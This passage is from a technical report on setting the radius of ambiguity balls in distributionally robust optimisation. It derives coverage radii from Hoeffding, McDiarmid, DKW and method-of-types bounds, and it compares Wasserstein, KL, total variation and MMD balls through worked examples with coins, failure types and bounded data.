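# Setting the radius of an ambiguity ball from concentration bounds, and the use of product distributions

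## What an ambiguity ball is and what its radius guarantees

An ambiguity ball is the set of probability distributions within a chosen distance, called the radius, of a distribution estimated from data. Statisticians and operations researchers use it to bound how badly a decision or fitted model based on a limited sample could turn out. They choose the radius using concentration inequalities, which are upper bounds on the probability that a quantity computed from a sample is far from the value it estimates. Such an inequality gives a radius at which the ball contains, with a stated probability, the distribution that generated the data.

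Ambiguity balls are used in distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution and minimises the expected loss under it. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the loss from the worst outcome in a set. Distributionally robust optimisation uses probabilities but treats the distribution as uncertain. It is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before learning the demand. In Scarf's version, the seller knows only the mean and variance of that demand. Most early work used sets of this kind, but very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these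 sets always include some that ample data would rule out. With a ball, the analyst can reduce the radius as data accumulate.

### Losses, samples and the worst case

Let P be the unknown true distribution. It generates N independent observations, each a list of d numbers. The empirical distribution, P̂, gives weight 1/N to each observed point. A loss function ℓ(x, ξ) gives the loss from decision x when the outcome is ξ. The analyst cares about the expected loss under P but can compute only the expected loss under P̂, which is the average loss over the sample.

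For a decision fixed before the data arrive, the sample average loss is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. But if the analyst picks the decision with the lowest sample average, that average tends to underestimate the decision's true loss. Suppose there are twenty bets, each with a true expected gain of zero. In most samples at least one shows a profit by luck, and the analyst picks it, though its expected gain is still zero. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, show that the expected value of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expected values. On average, therefore, the sample loss of the chosen decision is no higher than the lowest achievable expected loss, while its true loss is no lower. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and in machine learning it is called overfitting.

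Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the sample average by a more cautious figure. Write B for the ambiguity ball and E_Q for the expected value under a distribution Q. The problem becomes

minimise over x: sup over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)],

where "sup" is the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. Blanchet and colleagues describe the inner step as an adversary who may pick any distribution in the set once the decision is on the table.

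### Measuring distance with piles of dirt

Defining a ball requires a distance between distributions. The next section compares several, of which the Wasserstein distance is the most common in this literature. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains it as the least work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another. Suppose one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and another has half at 1 and half at 7. Moving the dirt from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 7 covers distances of 1 and 3, an average of 2. Swapping the destinations gives distances of 7 and 3, an average of 5. The first plan has the smallest average of any plan, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.

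That is the case p = 1. For any p of at least 1, a transport plan is a joint distribution of two points whose marginals are the two distributions, and

W_p(Q, Q′) = ( least average of ‖ξ − ξ′‖^p over all plans )^(1/p).

With p = 2, the distance in the example is the square root of (1 + 9)/2, or about 2.24. A larger p gives more weight to probability mass that moves far, and W_p is never smaller than W_1.

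Papers differ in whether they take the root, so it helps to check when comparing them. The quantity before the root is the transport cost, T_p, which equals 5 in the example with p = 2. Blanchet and colleagues define their ball by a limit on transport cost, which they call δ. This report always uses ε for a radius and δ for a probability of failure.

The ambiguity ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(Q, P̂) ≤ ε. When ε = 0, it contains only P̂, and the robust problem reduces to ordinary averaging over the sample. When ε > 0, it also contains continuous distributions, because the mass at each observed point can be spread over a small enough neighbourhood to keep W_p within ε.

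### The coverage argument

Call it coverage when the ball contains the true distribution. The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. A concentration inequality gives Pr( W_p(P, P̂) ≥ ε ) ≤ g(N, ε), where g falls as N or ε grows.
2. Setting g(N, ε) = δ and solving for ε gives a radius at which coverage has probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Under coverage, E_P[ℓ] ≤ sup over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ], for every loss function ℓ.

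Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, carry this out for W_1. They assume that P has light tails, meaning roughly that extreme values become exponentially rare. For a radius of at most 1 and a dimension other than 2, their inequality has g(N, ε) = c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^k), where k is the larger of d and 2, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives c₂ N ε^k = ln(c₁/δ), and therefore

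ε = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂ N) )^(1/k).

The constants depend on how light the tails of P are. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) notes that nobody can know P's tail constants exactly in practice, because P is unknown. Without outside knowledge, such as hard limits on the range of the data, the formula gives the rate at which the radius shrinks but not its actual size.

If P is in the ball, the worst expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under P. This holds for every loss function, which gives the method its strength. If an analyst instead computes a separate 95% bound for each candidate decision, each bound fails on its own 5% of samples, and a search through a thousand candidates for the most flattering figure may well end on one whose bound has failed. With the ball, the bounds for all candidates can fail only when P lies outside it. Kuhn and colleagues therefore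 put the words "for all loss functions" inside the probability when they state the guarantee in their 2019 tutorial, so the bound applies even to a decision chosen after seeing the data, including the one that solves the robust problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the optimal value of that problem a certificate for the decision's performance.

The argument also does not depend on the centre being the empirical distribution. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, builds on this by allowing the centre to come from any predictive model and the radius from a second model, provided that the ball still contains P with the required probability. In Guo's experiments, the learned and calibrated sets could improve reliability but did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

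### What is random and what is fixed

"95% coverage" means that at least 95% of samples would produce a ball containing P, not that P has a 95% chance of lying in a particular ball. P is fixed, and the ball's centre varies with the sample. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) states that the ball contains the unknown distribution with probability at least 1 − δ "over the draw" of the samples. If a thousand analysts each collected their own N observations from the same source and applied the same radius formula, about 950 or more should get a ball that contains P. None of them could tell from the data alone whether theirs did. If a ball does not contain P, the argument puts no limit on how far the true loss exceeds the certificate.

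An ambiguity ball works like a confidence interval, but for a whole distribution instead of one number. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also read the ball as the set of hypotheses that pass a goodness-of-fit test, with the radius as the threshold. On either reading, if an analyst tries several radii and keeps the one with the most favorable bound, the stated probability is no longer guaranteed, because a radius that depends on the data needs its own proof of coverage.

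### A coin

Suppose tails is coded as 0 and heads as 1, and two coins land heads with probabilities q and r. The optimal transport plan between their distributions moves a mass of |q − r| across a distance of 1, so W_1 is |q − r|. The ball around a sample is therefore an interval of probabilities of heads.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, bounds the error of an average of N independent observations that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the average misses its expected value by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

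ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

For N = 100 and δ = 0.05 the radius is 0.136. There are no unknown constants, because the inequality holds for every coin.

Suppose 40 of the 100 tosses came up heads. The ball contains every coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.264 and 0.536. A bet that pays 10 on heads and costs 5 on tails gains an average of 1 per toss on this sample. Under the least favourable coin in the ball, at 0.264, it loses an average of 1.04 per toss. Declining costs nothing under any coin, so the robust choice is to decline. After 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the radius is 0.043, the bet still gains about 0.36 per toss under the worst coin in the ball, and the robust choice is to accept. If the coin's true chance of heads was 0.4, the analyst with 100 tosses gave up a good bet in exchange for the guarantee.

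The worst case differs from the sample average by 0.136 × 15, the radius times the gap between the two payoffs. Kuhn and colleagues show in the tutorial that a similar result holds well beyond coins. In a W_1 ball, the worst expected loss exceeds the sample average by at most ε times the steepest slope of the loss function.

The coin example also shows how the radius depends on the choice of distance. For two coins with heads probabilities q and r, the transport cost T_p is |q − r| for every p, so W_2, the square root of T_2, is √|q − r|. The same interval of coins therefore has radius 0.136 in W_1 and 0.369 in W_2. Mistaking a bound on T_2 for a bound on W_2 gives a ball that is far too small.

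### Three meanings of "product"

A product distribution is a joint distribution whose components are independent. Papers on ambiguity balls use the term, or its symbol, for three different things, often on the same page and without saying so.

Independent draws are the most basic of these. If the data form a table of N rows, one per observation, and the rows are independent with the same distribution P, then the whole table follows the N-fold product of P, usually written P^N. The probabilities in the coverage argument are probabilities under P^N, and Hoeffding's inequality also needs this independence.

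Independent components concern the columns of the table. If each observation consists of K parts that do not influence one another and share no common cause, then P is a product of K smaller distributions. Independence of the rows does not imply this. If two fair coins are glued together so that they always show the same face, repeated tosses of the pair are independent even though each coin's result determines the other's. A product distribution with the same marginals would give probability one half to the coins showing different faces, which never happens. When the components are independent, the analyst can recombine the observed values of each column into a product empirical distribution with up to N^K points instead of N. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) reports that an ambiguity set centred at this distribution contains the true distribution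 with significantly higher probability than one centred at the ordinary empirical distribution.

An analyst with one sample from each of two systems may need both balls to contain their system's true distribution. If the samples are independent and each ball has coverage 0.95, both do so with probability at least 0.95², or 0.9025. Without independence, adding the two failure probabilities still gives a bound of at least 0.90. Independence between the samples therefore raises the bound by a quarter of a percentage point and doesn't change the shape of either ball. Independence between components, however, can change how fast the radius shrinks.

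### The trade-off in the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say an ambiguity set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision needlessly conservative. If the radius ε is too small, the optimiser's curse returns, and at ε = 0 it returns in full. If the radius is too large, the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. For ten tosses of a coin and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.43. If four of the ten tosses land heads, the ball contains every probability of heads from 0 to 0.83. At a radius of 1, the ball contains every possible coin, so the worst expected loss is the loss from the worst single outcome, as in plain robust optimisation.

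Shrinking the radius takes more data than raising the confidence level. Halving the radius of the coin's ambiguity ball takes four times as many tosses, whereas cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005 at N = 100 widens the radius only from 0.136 to 0.173.

For some losses, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is infinite at every positive radius, even if the ball contains the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a squared loss and a W_1 ball around a distribution with all its mass at 0. Moving a probability of 0.00001 to the point 1,000 gives a distribution at a W_1 distance of only 0.01, but raises the expected loss from 0 to 10. Moving a smaller mass proportionally further keeps the distance at 0.01 and raises the expected loss more, without limit. To keep the worst case finite, the loss must grow slowly enough for the chosen distance, which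 for W_1 means at most linearly.

When it does, the two demands on the radius become easier to meet together as data accumulate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the radius can shrink to zero as N grows even if δ also falls towards zero, for instance as exp(−√N). Under mild continuity conditions on the loss, the certificate then converges to the best loss achievable under the true distribution.

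At realistic sample sizes, the coverage radius tends to be larger than necessary. For a fair coin tossed 100 times, the ball of radius 0.136 misses the true distribution P in about 0.7% of samples, although the analyst was prepared to accept 5%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn expect their own formula to give too large a radius as well. They add that the certificate can remain a valid bound even when the ball misses P, so coverage is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee, and a smaller radius is sometimes enough.

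## Choosing a distance between distributions

In the coin example, the choice between W_1 and W_2 changed only the numerical value of the radius, because both gave the same set of coins. With more than two outcomes, the distance also determines which distributions are in the ball, and for some distances no useful radius gives coverage. Researchers mostly choose among φ-divergences, total variation, Wasserstein distances and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

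### Distances as collections of test functions

Total variation, W_1 and MMD share a common form. Take a collection F of functions of the outcome, and look for the one whose expected value differs most between the two distributions:

distance(Q, P̂) = sup over f in F of ( E_Q[f] − E_P̂[f] ).

If F is the set of functions with values between 0 and 1, the formula gives the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P̂ assign to the same event. If F is the set of functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the formula gives W_1, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. If F is the set of functions whose norm in a chosen function space is at most 1, the formula gives MMD.

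Suppose a loss equals c times a function in F, plus a constant. If P lies in the ball, the expected loss under P is at most cε above the sample average. For total variation, c is the gap between the highest and lowest possible loss. For W_1 it is the steepest slope of the loss, and for MMD it is the norm of the loss. A larger F gives this bound for more losses, but the sample must then agree with P on more functions at once, so the coverage radius shrinks more slowly as the sample grows.

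### φ-divergences

A φ-divergence compares two distributions outcome by outcome, through the ratio of their probabilities. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0,

D_φ(Q, P̂) = Σ P̂(i) φ( Q(i) / P̂(i) ), summed over the outcomes i.

The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has φ(s) = s ln s − s + 1, and the sum simplifies to

KL(Q, P̂) = Σ Q(i) ln( Q(i) / P̂(i) ).

Taking φ(s) = ½|s − 1| gives total variation again. For a finite set of outcomes, total variation is half the L1 distance ‖Q − P̂‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences |Q(i) − P̂(i)|.

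Taking φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. A formula in the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that the expected loss under any distribution in a χ² ball of radius ε exceeds the sample average by at most √(εV), where V is the variance of the loss in the sample. A χ² ball therefore works much like a penalty on variance.

These ratios don't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If every observed demand was 10 units, moving a little probability to 11 units changes the divergence by the same amount as moving it to 1,000.

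The order of the two arguments matters for KL. Suppose a machine can fail in ten ways, the rarest of which accounts for 0.1% of failures. A sample of 1,000 failures misses the rarest type with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. In those samples P̂ gives it probability zero and KL(P, P̂) is infinite, so the ball KL(Q, P̂) ≤ ε excludes P however large ε is, and coverage cannot exceed 63%.

The reversed ball, KL(P̂, Q) ≤ ε, doesn't have this problem, because KL(P̂, Q) stays finite when Q gives probability to unseen outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues call it the likelihood ambiguity set. For a finite set of outcomes, it contains exactly the distributions that give the observed sample at least a certain probability.

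### Coverage radii for a finite set of outcomes

Let k be the number of possible outcomes. Tsachy Weissman and co-authors showed in 2003 that

Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^k − 2) exp(−Nε²/2).

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest value of P̂(A) − P(A) over all events A, so it reaches ε only if some event's share of the sample exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. For one event, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−2N(ε/2)²) = exp(−Nε²/2). Of the 2^k events, the empty event and the certain event always have sample shares equal to their true probabilities, so adding the chances for the other 2^k − 2 gives the bound. With k = 2, it reduces to the bound for the coin.

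Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

ε = √( 2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / N ).

For k = 10, N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the L1 radius is 0.141, which is 0.070 in total variation. With ten equally likely outcomes, the L1 distance between the empirical and true distributions averages about 0.076. When k is large, ln(2^k) is the main term, so N must grow in proportion to k to keep the radius fixed.

The corresponding bound for KL comes from the method of types, which groups samples by how often each outcome occurs. The probability of drawing any particular list of counts is at most exp(−N·KL(P̂, P)), where P̂ is the empirical distribution for those counts. Each of the k counts lies between 0 and N, so there are at most (N + 1)^k lists. Summing over the lists with a divergence of at least ε gives

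Let P̂ be the empirical distribution of N independent samples from a distribution P on k outcomes. Then Pr( KL(P̂, P) ≥ ε ) ≤ (N + 1)^k exp(−Nε). Setting the right side equal to δ gives the radius ε = ( k ln(N + 1) + ln(1/δ) ) / N, and the KL ball of this radius around P̂ contains P with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the same k, N and δ, the radius is 0.072. This bound applies to the likelihood ball only.

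The two radii are close in value, but they use different measures of distance. If some group of outcomes makes up half the sample, the KL ball of radius 0.072 contains distributions at a total variation distance of about 0.18, well outside the total variation ball. Much of this excess comes from the crude count of lists. Counting them exactly lowers the KL radius to 0.052. The G-test, a standard goodness-of-fit test, uses a large-sample approximation that would give a radius of only 0.0085, but this approximation has no guarantee for finite N.

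The KL ball limits the probability of rare outcomes more tightly than the total variation ball once the sample is large. If an outcome never appears in 1,000 draws, both balls allow it a probability of up to about 0.070. After 100,000 draws without it, the total variation ball allows up to 0.0070 and the KL ball only 0.0012, because the KL radius shrinks almost as fast as 1/N.

Total variation has the advantage of allowing for contaminated data. Kuhn and colleagues connect it to Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which a fraction of the observations comes from an arbitrary contaminating source. A total variation ball whose radius equals that fraction allows for such contamination, however extreme the bad values are. With a finite sample, the analyst must add the sampling radius to that fraction.

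### Why a divergence ball misses a continuous truth

Now suppose P is continuous, such as a distribution of waiting times recorded without rounding. P gives probability zero to any finite set of points, including the N sample points, while P̂ gives the sample points probability one. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the largest possible value, however large N is. KL is infinite in both orders, because each distribution puts all its mass where the other has none.

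For a general φ, the divergence between a continuous true distribution P and the empirical distribution P̂ is φ(0) + φ_∞, where φ_∞ is the limit of φ(s)/s as s grows. This is the largest value the divergence can take, so a φ-divergence ball around P̂ contains P only if it contains every distribution. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) notes that once the radius reaches this value, the worst case puts all its mass where the loss is highest, whatever the data.

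Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, state the limitation more strictly, saying that such a ball contains only distributions on the observed points. That is true of the balls KL(Q, P̂) ≤ ε and χ²(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, but in a total variation ball of radius 0.1, a tenth of the mass may go anywhere and only the rest must stay on the sample.

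The bounds above apply directly when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, as with failure types or survey answers.

Otherwise, the analyst can divide the range of the data into k cells, fixed before seeing the sample, and apply the finite bounds to the cell probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) describes an earlier model that limits the φ-divergence from an empirical distribution over cells. The ball then contains the true cell probabilities but does not restrict where the mass lies within each cell, so a valid certificate must use the highest loss in each cell. Smaller cells reduce the resulting overestimate, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. Ten cells per axis in three dimensions make 1,000 cells. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the total variation radius is then 0.59, so more than half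 the mass could be in the wrong cells.

Another option is to smooth the centre. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe work that replaces P̂ with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each observation into a small bump. A divergence ball around this continuous centre can contain a continuous P. But its coverage radius depends on how smooth the density of P is, which we cannot establish from the data. If P's mass lies in stripes that are much thinner than the bumps and separated by wide gaps, the smoothed centre stays almost as far from P as the empirical distribution was.

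The analyst can also give up coverage and only bound the expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues report a result of Henry Lam (2019) for likelihood balls around the empirical distribution. If the radius shrinks as 1/N, the worst-case expected loss gives the least conservative upper confidence bound in the large-sample limit, even for continuous data, where the ball never contains P. The analyst then cannot use coverage to argue that the bound holds for every loss at once.

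### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel κ(x, y), a function that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Weighted sums of the bumps κ(x, ·), together with their limits, form a function space H with a norm ‖·‖_H. Each distribution Q has a mean embedding μ_Q, the average bump E_Q[κ(ξ, ·)], and

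MMD(Q, P̂) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P̂‖_H.

Suppose κ(x, x) ≤ M for every x, so each bump κ(x, ·) has norm at most √M. The coverage radius follows in three steps.

1. The difference μ_P̂ − μ_P is an average of N independent terms, each with mean zero and an expected squared norm of at most M. The expected squared norm of the average is therefore at most M/N, and the expected MMD is at most √(M/N).
2. Replacing one observation changes the MMD by at most 2√M/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that depend only slightly on each observation, then gives Pr( MMD ≥ √(M/N) + t ) ≤ exp(−Nt²/(2M)).
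3. Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √(M/N) · ( 1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)) ).

The dimension d does not appear, and P need not have light tails. A Gaussian kernel has M = 1, so for N = 1000 and δ = 0.05 the radius is 0.109. Staib and Jegelka use a slightly looser version, 2√(M/N) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N), which gives 0.141. Their second term should contain a factor √M, because multiplying the kernel by a constant rescales every MMD. The omission is harmless when M is at most 1, but their radius can be too small when M is large.

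MMD has a fast rate but is a weaker distance, so its ball can include distributions very far from P. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions and the Gaussian kernel has bandwidth 1. If we shift a copy of P by a million units, the copy's MMD from a typical sample of 1,000 points from P is about 0.096, which is inside the coverage radius of 0.109. This happens because points in ten dimensions are mostly so far apart that the kernel is close to zero for nearly all pairs, whether or not one group has moved. The ball still has the stated coverage, but the certificate is useless for a loss that rises steadily with the outcome, because the worst case over the ball is infinite.

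MMD coverage is useful mainly for losses in H. Staib and Jegelka prove that the worst case for these losses is at most the sample average plus ε‖ℓ‖_H. Every function in H is bounded by √M times its norm, so linear and squared losses on unbounded data are not in H. For many kernels, functions in H can approximate other losses closely, but the norm of the approximation may be very large. A wider bandwidth would exclude the shifted copy, but it would also increase the norms of losses with fine detail. The bound can therefore depend on the dimension through ‖ℓ‖_H, even though ε does not.

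The worst-case problem is also harder to solve. Staib and Jegelka let the adversary choose any function in H within ε of μ_P̂. Many such functions are not the mean embedding of any probability distribution, but that constraint is difficult to impose. Dropping it gives a valid upper bound that may be loose. Computing ‖ℓ‖_H can also be difficult, and even for squared error, a model may lie in H while its loss does not. For Gaussian kernels, they address this by measuring the loss in a space with the smaller bandwidth σ/√2, where the norm of a product of two functions is at most the product of their norms in H.

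### The case for and against Wasserstein balls

Supporters of Wasserstein balls argue that because these balls include continuous distributions, they can contain a continuous true distribution without smoothing or binning. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart outcomes are, so a small measurement error in every observation produces a small W_1, whereas it can produce a total variation distance of 1. Kuhn and colleagues add in their 2019 tutorial that the robust problem often reduces to a convex problem that standard methods can solve. The slope bound on the worst case is also simple to compute for many models.

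Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, make most of the same argument. They also say that KL balls are limited to discrete distributions, which is true for an empirical centre but not for a continuous one. Their claim that Wasserstein sets are robust to outliers needs qualifying, because if 1% of the observations are errors 1,000 units from their true values, the centre can move by 10 in W_1 but by at most 0.01 in total variation.

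The main objection to the Wasserstein distance is that the coverage radius shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/d) in high dimensions. Staib and Jegelka also object that Wasserstein problems take more computation and that the known results need restrictive assumptions about the loss. They add that existing work measured distance between data points almost entirely with variants of Euclidean distance, which may suit images poorly. Later theory has partly answered these objections, since the duality results that make the problems solvable hold for very general spaces and metrics, according to the 2024 survey. The slow coverage rate remains. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) avoid it in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* by bounding the expected loss without relying on coverage. Their radius is of order N^(−1/2), but they assume a bounded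 sample space and smooth losses.

Ehyaei and colleagues favour Wasserstein distances but criticise the plain ball because, when the variables have a causal or temporal structure, it contains many distributions that violate that structure. Guarding against these distributions makes the model too conservative. The 2024 survey gives an extreme example of conservatism in a portfolio problem, where the robust choice becomes an equal split among all available assets, regardless of the data, as the Wasserstein radius grows without limit.

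W_1 seems preferable for numerical data in a few dimensions, because its slow rate does little harm there and a limit on the slope of a loss is easy to check. For unordered categories, total variation or the likelihood ball gives an explicit radius with no unknown constants. MMD is most attractive in high dimensions, if the analyst can bound the norm of the loss. The numerical radii in the table are for N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, with k = 10 for finite outcomes and M = 1 for MMD. "Range" means the highest possible loss minus the lowest.

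| Ball around P̂ | What it contains | Conditions for coverage | Coverage radius | Worst case exceeds sample average by at most | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P̂, Q) ≤ ε (likelihood) | Distributions that make the sample likely enough, including some with unseen outcomes | Finite outcomes | (k ln(N + 1) + ln(1/δ))/N = 0.072 | √(ε/2) × range | Categories with rare outcomes and large samples |
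| KL(Q, P̂) ≤ ε or χ²(Q, P̂) ≤ ε | Reweightings of the observed points | Every possible outcome must appear in the sample | None that holds for every P | √(ε/2) × range for KL; √(ε × sample variance of the loss) for χ² | Variance penalties, or guarantees that do not need coverage |
| TV(Q, P̂) ≤ ε | Distributions that move at most a share ε of the mass, to any distance | Finite outcomes | ½√(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ)/N) = 0.070 | ε × range | Unordered categories, contaminated data |
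| W_1(Q, P̂) ≤ ε | Discrete and continuous distributions reached by moving mass an average distance of at most ε | Bounded range or light tails, with known constants | Order N^(−1/d) for d above 2 | ε × steepest slope of the loss | Numerical data in few dimensions |
| MMD(Q, P̂) ≤ ε | Distributions that the kernel barely distinguishes from the sample | Bounded kernel | √(M/N)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) = 0.109 | ε × norm of the loss in H | High-dimensional data with a smooth, bounded loss |

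## Computing an explicit radius for bounded data

The light-tails formula of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn does not give a usable number for the radius, because its two constants depend on the unknown distribution P. An analyst does not need those constants if every possible observation lies in a known bounded set. Let D be the diameter of that set, the largest distance between any two of its points. For an exam marked from 0 to 100, D is 100. The analyst has to determine D from knowledge of how the data arise, because a sample can easily miss the extremes.

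### A mean plus a deviation

As with MMD, the calculation first bounds the expected value of W_1(P̂, P) and then bounds how much the distance is likely to exceed that value, which is the easier step.

If one of the N observations changes, a mass of 1/N moves a distance of at most D, so the W_1 distance between the old and new empirical distributions is at most D/N. By the triangle inequality, W_1(P̂, P) also changes by at most D/N.

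McDiarmid's inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, applies to any function f of N independent observations that changes by at most c when one observation changes:

Pr( f − E[f] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (Nc²) ).

The proof reveals the observations one at a time and tracks the expected value of f given those revealed so far. Each new observation can shift that expectation only within a range of width c, so f − E[f] is a sum of N bounded steps, to which Hoeffding's method applies. The sample must follow the product law P^N because, if later observations depended on the first, changing the first could change them all.

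Putting c = D/N and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

W_1(P̂, P) ≤ E[W_1(P̂, P)] + D √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

For D = 1, N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.0387. The formula is the same for single numbers, images or any other objects with a distance between them. Dimension affects the result only through D and the expected value.

### The unit interval

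In one dimension the expected value has a simple bound. Let F(x) be the probability that an observation is at most x, and let F_N(x) be the share of the sample that is at most x. To turn P̂ into P, a mass of |F_N(x) − F(x)| must cross the point x, so the total work is the area between the two curves:

W_1(P̂, P) = ∫ |F_N(x) − F(x)| dx.

At a fixed x, F_N(x) is the share of successes in N independent trials, each with success probability F(x). Its variance is F(x)(1 − F(x))/N, which is at most 1/(4N). The average size of the error is at most the standard deviation, so it is at most 1/(2√N). Integrating over an interval of length D gives

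E[W_1(P̂, P)] ≤ D / (2√N).

On [0, 1] with N = 1000, this is 0.0158. Adding the deviation of 0.0387 gives a radius of 0.0545.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a smaller one. It bounds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

Pr( sup over x of |F_N(x) − F(x)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

Its three authors proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. The area between the curves is at most D times the largest gap, so the radius is

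ε = D √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

or 0.043 in the example. Boissard (2011), in *Simple bounds for the convergence of empirical and occupation measures*, states this bound without the factor D, which is safe only if the interval has length 1 or less. For exam marks from 0 to 100, the radius would be a hundred times too small.

With D = 1, this is the formula that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a coin, so the radius already computed for coins also works for every distribution on [0, 1]. That radius cannot be made much smaller. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from one half by 0.031 or more in about 5.4% of samples, so no fixed radius below 0.031 can have 95% coverage for every distribution on the interval.

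### Why the W_2 radius is so much larger

An analyst who needs a W_2 ball can convert the W_1 radius. No two points are more than D apart, so |x − y|² ≤ D|x − y|. Averaging over the best plan for W_1 gives T_2 ≤ D·W_1, and therefore

W_2 ≤ √(D·W_1).

With W_1 = 0.043, this gives only 0.21.

The conversion is exact when all the misplaced mass has to cross the whole interval, as it does for a coin. If the share of heads is off by 0.031, W_2 is √0.031, or 0.176, so no fixed W_2 radius below 0.176 can have 95% coverage for every distribution on [0, 1]. For a uniform distribution, the mass needs to shift only slightly, and the root-mean-square value of W_2 is 1/√(6N), or 0.013. An analyst who cannot rule out gaps in the distribution must use the larger radius, which shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

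Applying McDiarmid's inequality directly to T_2 does not help. Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026) credit Weed and Bach with an inequality of this type for W_p^p in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*. Replacing one observation changes T_2 by at most D²/N, so for D = 1 the deviation term is again 0.0387, now in squared units. Its square root is 0.197, even without the mean.

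### Explicit constants in higher dimensions

The area formula applies only in one dimension, and the expected value is harder to bound in higher dimensions. The light-tails formula is based on a general theorem from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013). In *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, Fournier (2022) reworked the earlier proofs to get explicit constants, arguing that applied scientists need them.

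If the data lie in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate, then D = 1. Fournier's bounds on E[W_1] are then 2.42/√N for d = 1, (0.73 ln N + 1)/√N for d = 2, 3.72/N^(1/3) for d = 3 and 2.09/N^(1/5) for d = 5. His bound for d = 1 is almost five times the elementary bound of 0.5/√N, so his constants are worth using only for d ≥ 2.

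With N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, adding the deviation of 0.0387 gives radii of 0.23 in two dimensions, 0.41 in three and 0.56 in five. The five-dimensional radius is not useful, because a ball of radius 0.5 around a point mass at the cube's centre contains every distribution on the cube and requires no data.

For Euclidean distance, the analyst can multiply Fournier's bounds on the mean by √d, and D for the cube becomes √d. Fournier also derives Euclidean bounds directly, but in his tables these are smaller than the converted bounds only in about 15 or more dimensions.

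Data in many dimensions often lie near a curve or surface of much lower dimension. Fournier quotes a formula of Thibaut Le Gouic that can take advantage of this because it depends only on how many balls of each size it takes to cover the set where the data lie. Dedecker and colleagues prove full concentration inequalities that replace d with a covering dimension, defined by how fast that number grows as the balls shrink. They leave their constants unspecified, saying they made no effort to optimise them, so their inequalities give a rate but not an explicit radius.

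One published formula appears to avoid these difficulties, but it is wrong for finite samples. Chen and Paschalidis present a result of Ji and Lejeune (2018) for distributions on a finite set of diameter D, with the radius

ε = (D + ¾) ( ln(1/δ)/N + 2√( ln(1/δ)/N ) ).

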